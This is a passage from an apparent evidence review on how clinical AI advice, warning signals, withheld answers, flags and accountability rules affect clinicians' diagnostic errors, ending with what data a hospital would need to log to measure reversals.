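Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. In the group's earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points across six cases, so the signals may have undone about half of the damage, although the two trials used different physicians and models. The published summary does not report results separately for correct and incorrect advice, so it is unknown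 how much useful advice physicians rejected because of the signals. The trial also can't establish whether the traffic light or the reminder produced the gain, because the same physicians saw both.

The traffic light may also do worse outside the trial. Other models can easily detect a planted error if they get the diagnosis right themselves, but a model's own errors tend to fall on cases that are hard for models in general. On those cases, the other models may make the same mistake and turn the light green. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the same model that gave the advice.

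A green light on a wrong answer could be worse than no light. If a signal flags a share d of the system's errors, then:

s = d × s(flagged) + (1 − d) × s(unflagged)

The experiment with citations provides real figures for this formula. Physicians judged whether the model's sources supported its answer. In 48 cases, the physicians were right and the model was wrong. They saw no supporting source in 25 of these cases and gave up their correct answer in two (8%). They saw apparent support in the other 23 and gave up their correct answer in 15 (65%). So d was 52% and s was 35%.

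If physicians reacted the same way to a signal that flagged 80% of the system's errors, the share of correct answers they give up (s) would fall to about 19%. If the signal flagged only 25%, s would rise to about 51%. In several experiments, clinicians with no signal gave up a third of their correct answers. If these physicians would do the same, the signal would have to flag more than about 56% of the system's errors to reduce that share.

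A false warning also does harm. In the same experiment, physicians who were wrong rejected most of the correct answers that seemed to lack a supporting source, too. A hospital should therefore test a warning signal on the system's natural errors, and count both the errors it misses and the correct answers it flags.

A confidence figure from the system is simpler to provide, but it helps only if it is lower when the system is wrong. All the laypeople in Xu and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's confidence in each answer, and wrong answers still misled them. No group saw answers without confidence figures, so the experiment can't show whether the figures reduced the harm.

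### Withholding uncertain advice

A system could also give no answer when it is unsure. According to Columbia DBMI, Xu argues that medical AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. Withholding the answer goes further than a warning because it prevents clinicians from adopting the answer if it is wrong.

The citation experiment did not test withholding answers, but its counts allow a rough estimate of the effect. Withholding the model's answer whenever the physician saw no supporting source would have prevented two of the 17 reversals that followed wrong advice, but also 17 of the 110 corrections, assuming the physicians then kept their first answers. The rule would have done more harm than good, because physicians already rejected most of the wrong answers that lacked a source. Withholding helps most when the system's confidence is low but its answer would look convincing.

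How often a system would have to withhold an answer also matters. The model in that study searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and checked whether it had found enough evidence. It found enough within three attempts for only 2,207 of 4,855 test questions, so answering only those would have left more than half of the test questions unanswered.

A system that withholds an answer can still mislead clinicians. In the mammography experiments, readers seem to have taken a missing mark as a sign that an area was harmless. Such a system would need to show clearly whether it found no abnormality or was unable to judge.

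### Information instead of commands

A system can report a risk and leave the clinician to decide how to respond. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether this approach protects people from a biased model. They asked 438 clinicians to read eight summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and decide whether to send medical help or the police. Some clinicians saw an explicit recommendation, while others saw only a flag if the model had detected a risk of violence.

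The researchers trained one version of the model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Clinicians who worked without AI showed no such bias. When clinicians saw the biased recommendations, the odds that they called the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When they saw biased flags instead of recommendations, neither difference was significant.

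The next table shows how strongly clinicians followed the model. An odds ratio of 1 means the model's output had no effect on whether they called the police.

| Model | Recommendation to call the police | Flag for risk of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 2.82 | 0.87 (not significant) |
| Unbiased | 2.74 | 1.57 |

Flags thus greatly weakened the biased model's influence, but they also weakened the unbiased model's, which is a drawback if its advice was good. The scenarios had no confirmed right answers, so these figures can't be converted into reversals and corrections. Choosing between an ambulance and the police is also quite different from making a diagnosis.

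Making advice less prominent might have a similar effect. But Berner and colleagues' experiment with QMR did not vary the position of wrong suggestions, so it can't be used to estimate how many reversals a less conspicuous display would prevent.

AI Consult, the tool used in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, is an example of less intrusive advice. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda redesigned it to work in the background while clinicians filled in the patient's record. A green light requires no action, yellow offers advice, and red requires the clinician to review the advice before continuing. These colours indicate how urgently to respond, whereas those in Qazi and colleagues' trial indicated how far to trust the advice.

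In Agweyu and colleagues' trial of the tool, clinicians apparently ignored much of its good advice. The trial did not compare the quiet design with a more intrusive one, so it is unclear whether the design contributed to this.

### Accountability and training

Holding clinicians responsible for their decisions may not make them check a computer's advice, because a clinician who expects criticism for overruling the computer has a reason to agree with it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, examined this with radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer.

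The researchers used a sham AI that they had set up to give wrong advice on 12 X-rays. In some sessions, they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another they said the results would be deleted. The table covers only the X-rays with wrong advice.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Needless scans when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
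| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, suspicious areas outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice caused far more errors than either safeguard prevented. Deleting the AI's result significantly reduced needless scans but not missed cancers. Outlining suspicious areas significantly reduced missed cancers and also helped radiologists find more cancers when the AI was right.

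These effects are very uncertain. The analysis included only five radiologists, so the first column covers 20 readings per session and the second covers 40. Outlining corresponds to two or three fewer missed cancers, and deletion to about two fewer needless scans. The session with outlines always came last, after the radiologists had read the X-rays three times. The outlines also can't have pointed to the missed cancers, because the AI had called those X-rays normal and outlined nothing on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that outlines on other X-rays may have saved effort that the radiologists could spend on these.

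The results still suggest that the kind of accountability matters. A record that exposes every disagreement with the AI may encourage clinicians to defer to it. They would have less reason to defer if reviews checked whether they were right, including in cases where they wrongly agreed with the AI.

The evidence that training alone reduces the harm is weak. In Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial, planted errors misled physicians who had all learned about AI's limits. Hayden and colleagues' medical students had all learned about these limits too, yet some of their answers got worse after they used a chatbot. Neither study had an untrained group, so training may still have prevented some errors.

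Research on automation outside medicine, much of it in aviation, is also discouraging. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not remove complacency. But pilots monitoring instruments and doctors reading scans do different work, so this research does not prove that medical training fails, though it is a reason to test that training carefully.

### What a hospital would need to record

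A safeguard that works in a trial may fail with another system or on another ward. To check whether it works locally, a hospital would need to record four pieces of information for each consultation.

| Entry | What the hospital can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The clinician's first answer, before any advice | Whether a wrong final diagnosis replaced a correct one |
| The advice as the clinician saw it, with any warning signal | Whether wrong advice preceded the change |
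| The final answer | Whether the clinician followed the advice |
| The diagnosis as later confirmed | Whether the change was a correction or a reversal |

The system's advice is easy to leave out of a log. In the citation experiment, physicians dropped 23 correct answers, 17 after wrong advice and six after correct advice. A hospital that logged only the physicians' answers would have blamed the system's errors for all 23.

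Much of this information may already pass through the hospital's computers. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed system data from every consultation in Penda Health's clinics over eight months to study how clinicians used the decision support. Researchers can measure use and uptake from such logs, but uptake is desirable only when the advice is right. Penda had also audited 100 randomly selected cases from the tool's early use, noting how clinicians might have acted on its output.

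The confirmed diagnosis is the hardest entry to obtain. A further scan or biopsy will usually expose the mistake if a radiologist accepts a false alarm, but if a radiologist drops a correct suspicion of cancer because the AI found nothing, the patient goes home and nobody orders the test that would confirm it. A hospital that studied only patients with confirmed diagnoses would therefore miss many of its most dangerous reversals. It would also have to follow up a sample of cleared patients, or ask experts to review their cases without seeing the AI's advice.

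Recording a first answer also adds 57 to 92 seconds per case, which would take a doctor with 30 patients roughly 30 to 45 minutes a day, although routine cases should be quicker than the difficult ones in Everett and colleagues' trial. The hospital could instead ask for first answers in a random tenth of consultations. It could also keep the log separate from patients' files, in case a permanent record of disagreement makes clinicians more deferential. Bernstein and colleagues tested only deletion, so it is unclear whether a separate log would avoid that effect.

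The number of consultations needed to measure the reversal rate depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose clinicians are right at first in 90% of cases, the advice is wrong in 2% of those, and clinicians adopt the error a third of the time. A log of 10,000 consultations would contain about 180 opportunities for a reversal and 60 reversals, enough to estimate the rate per opportunity at roughly 26% to 40%. A log of 500 would contain about nine opportunities and three reversals, too few to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Smaller hospitals would therefore have to pool their records.
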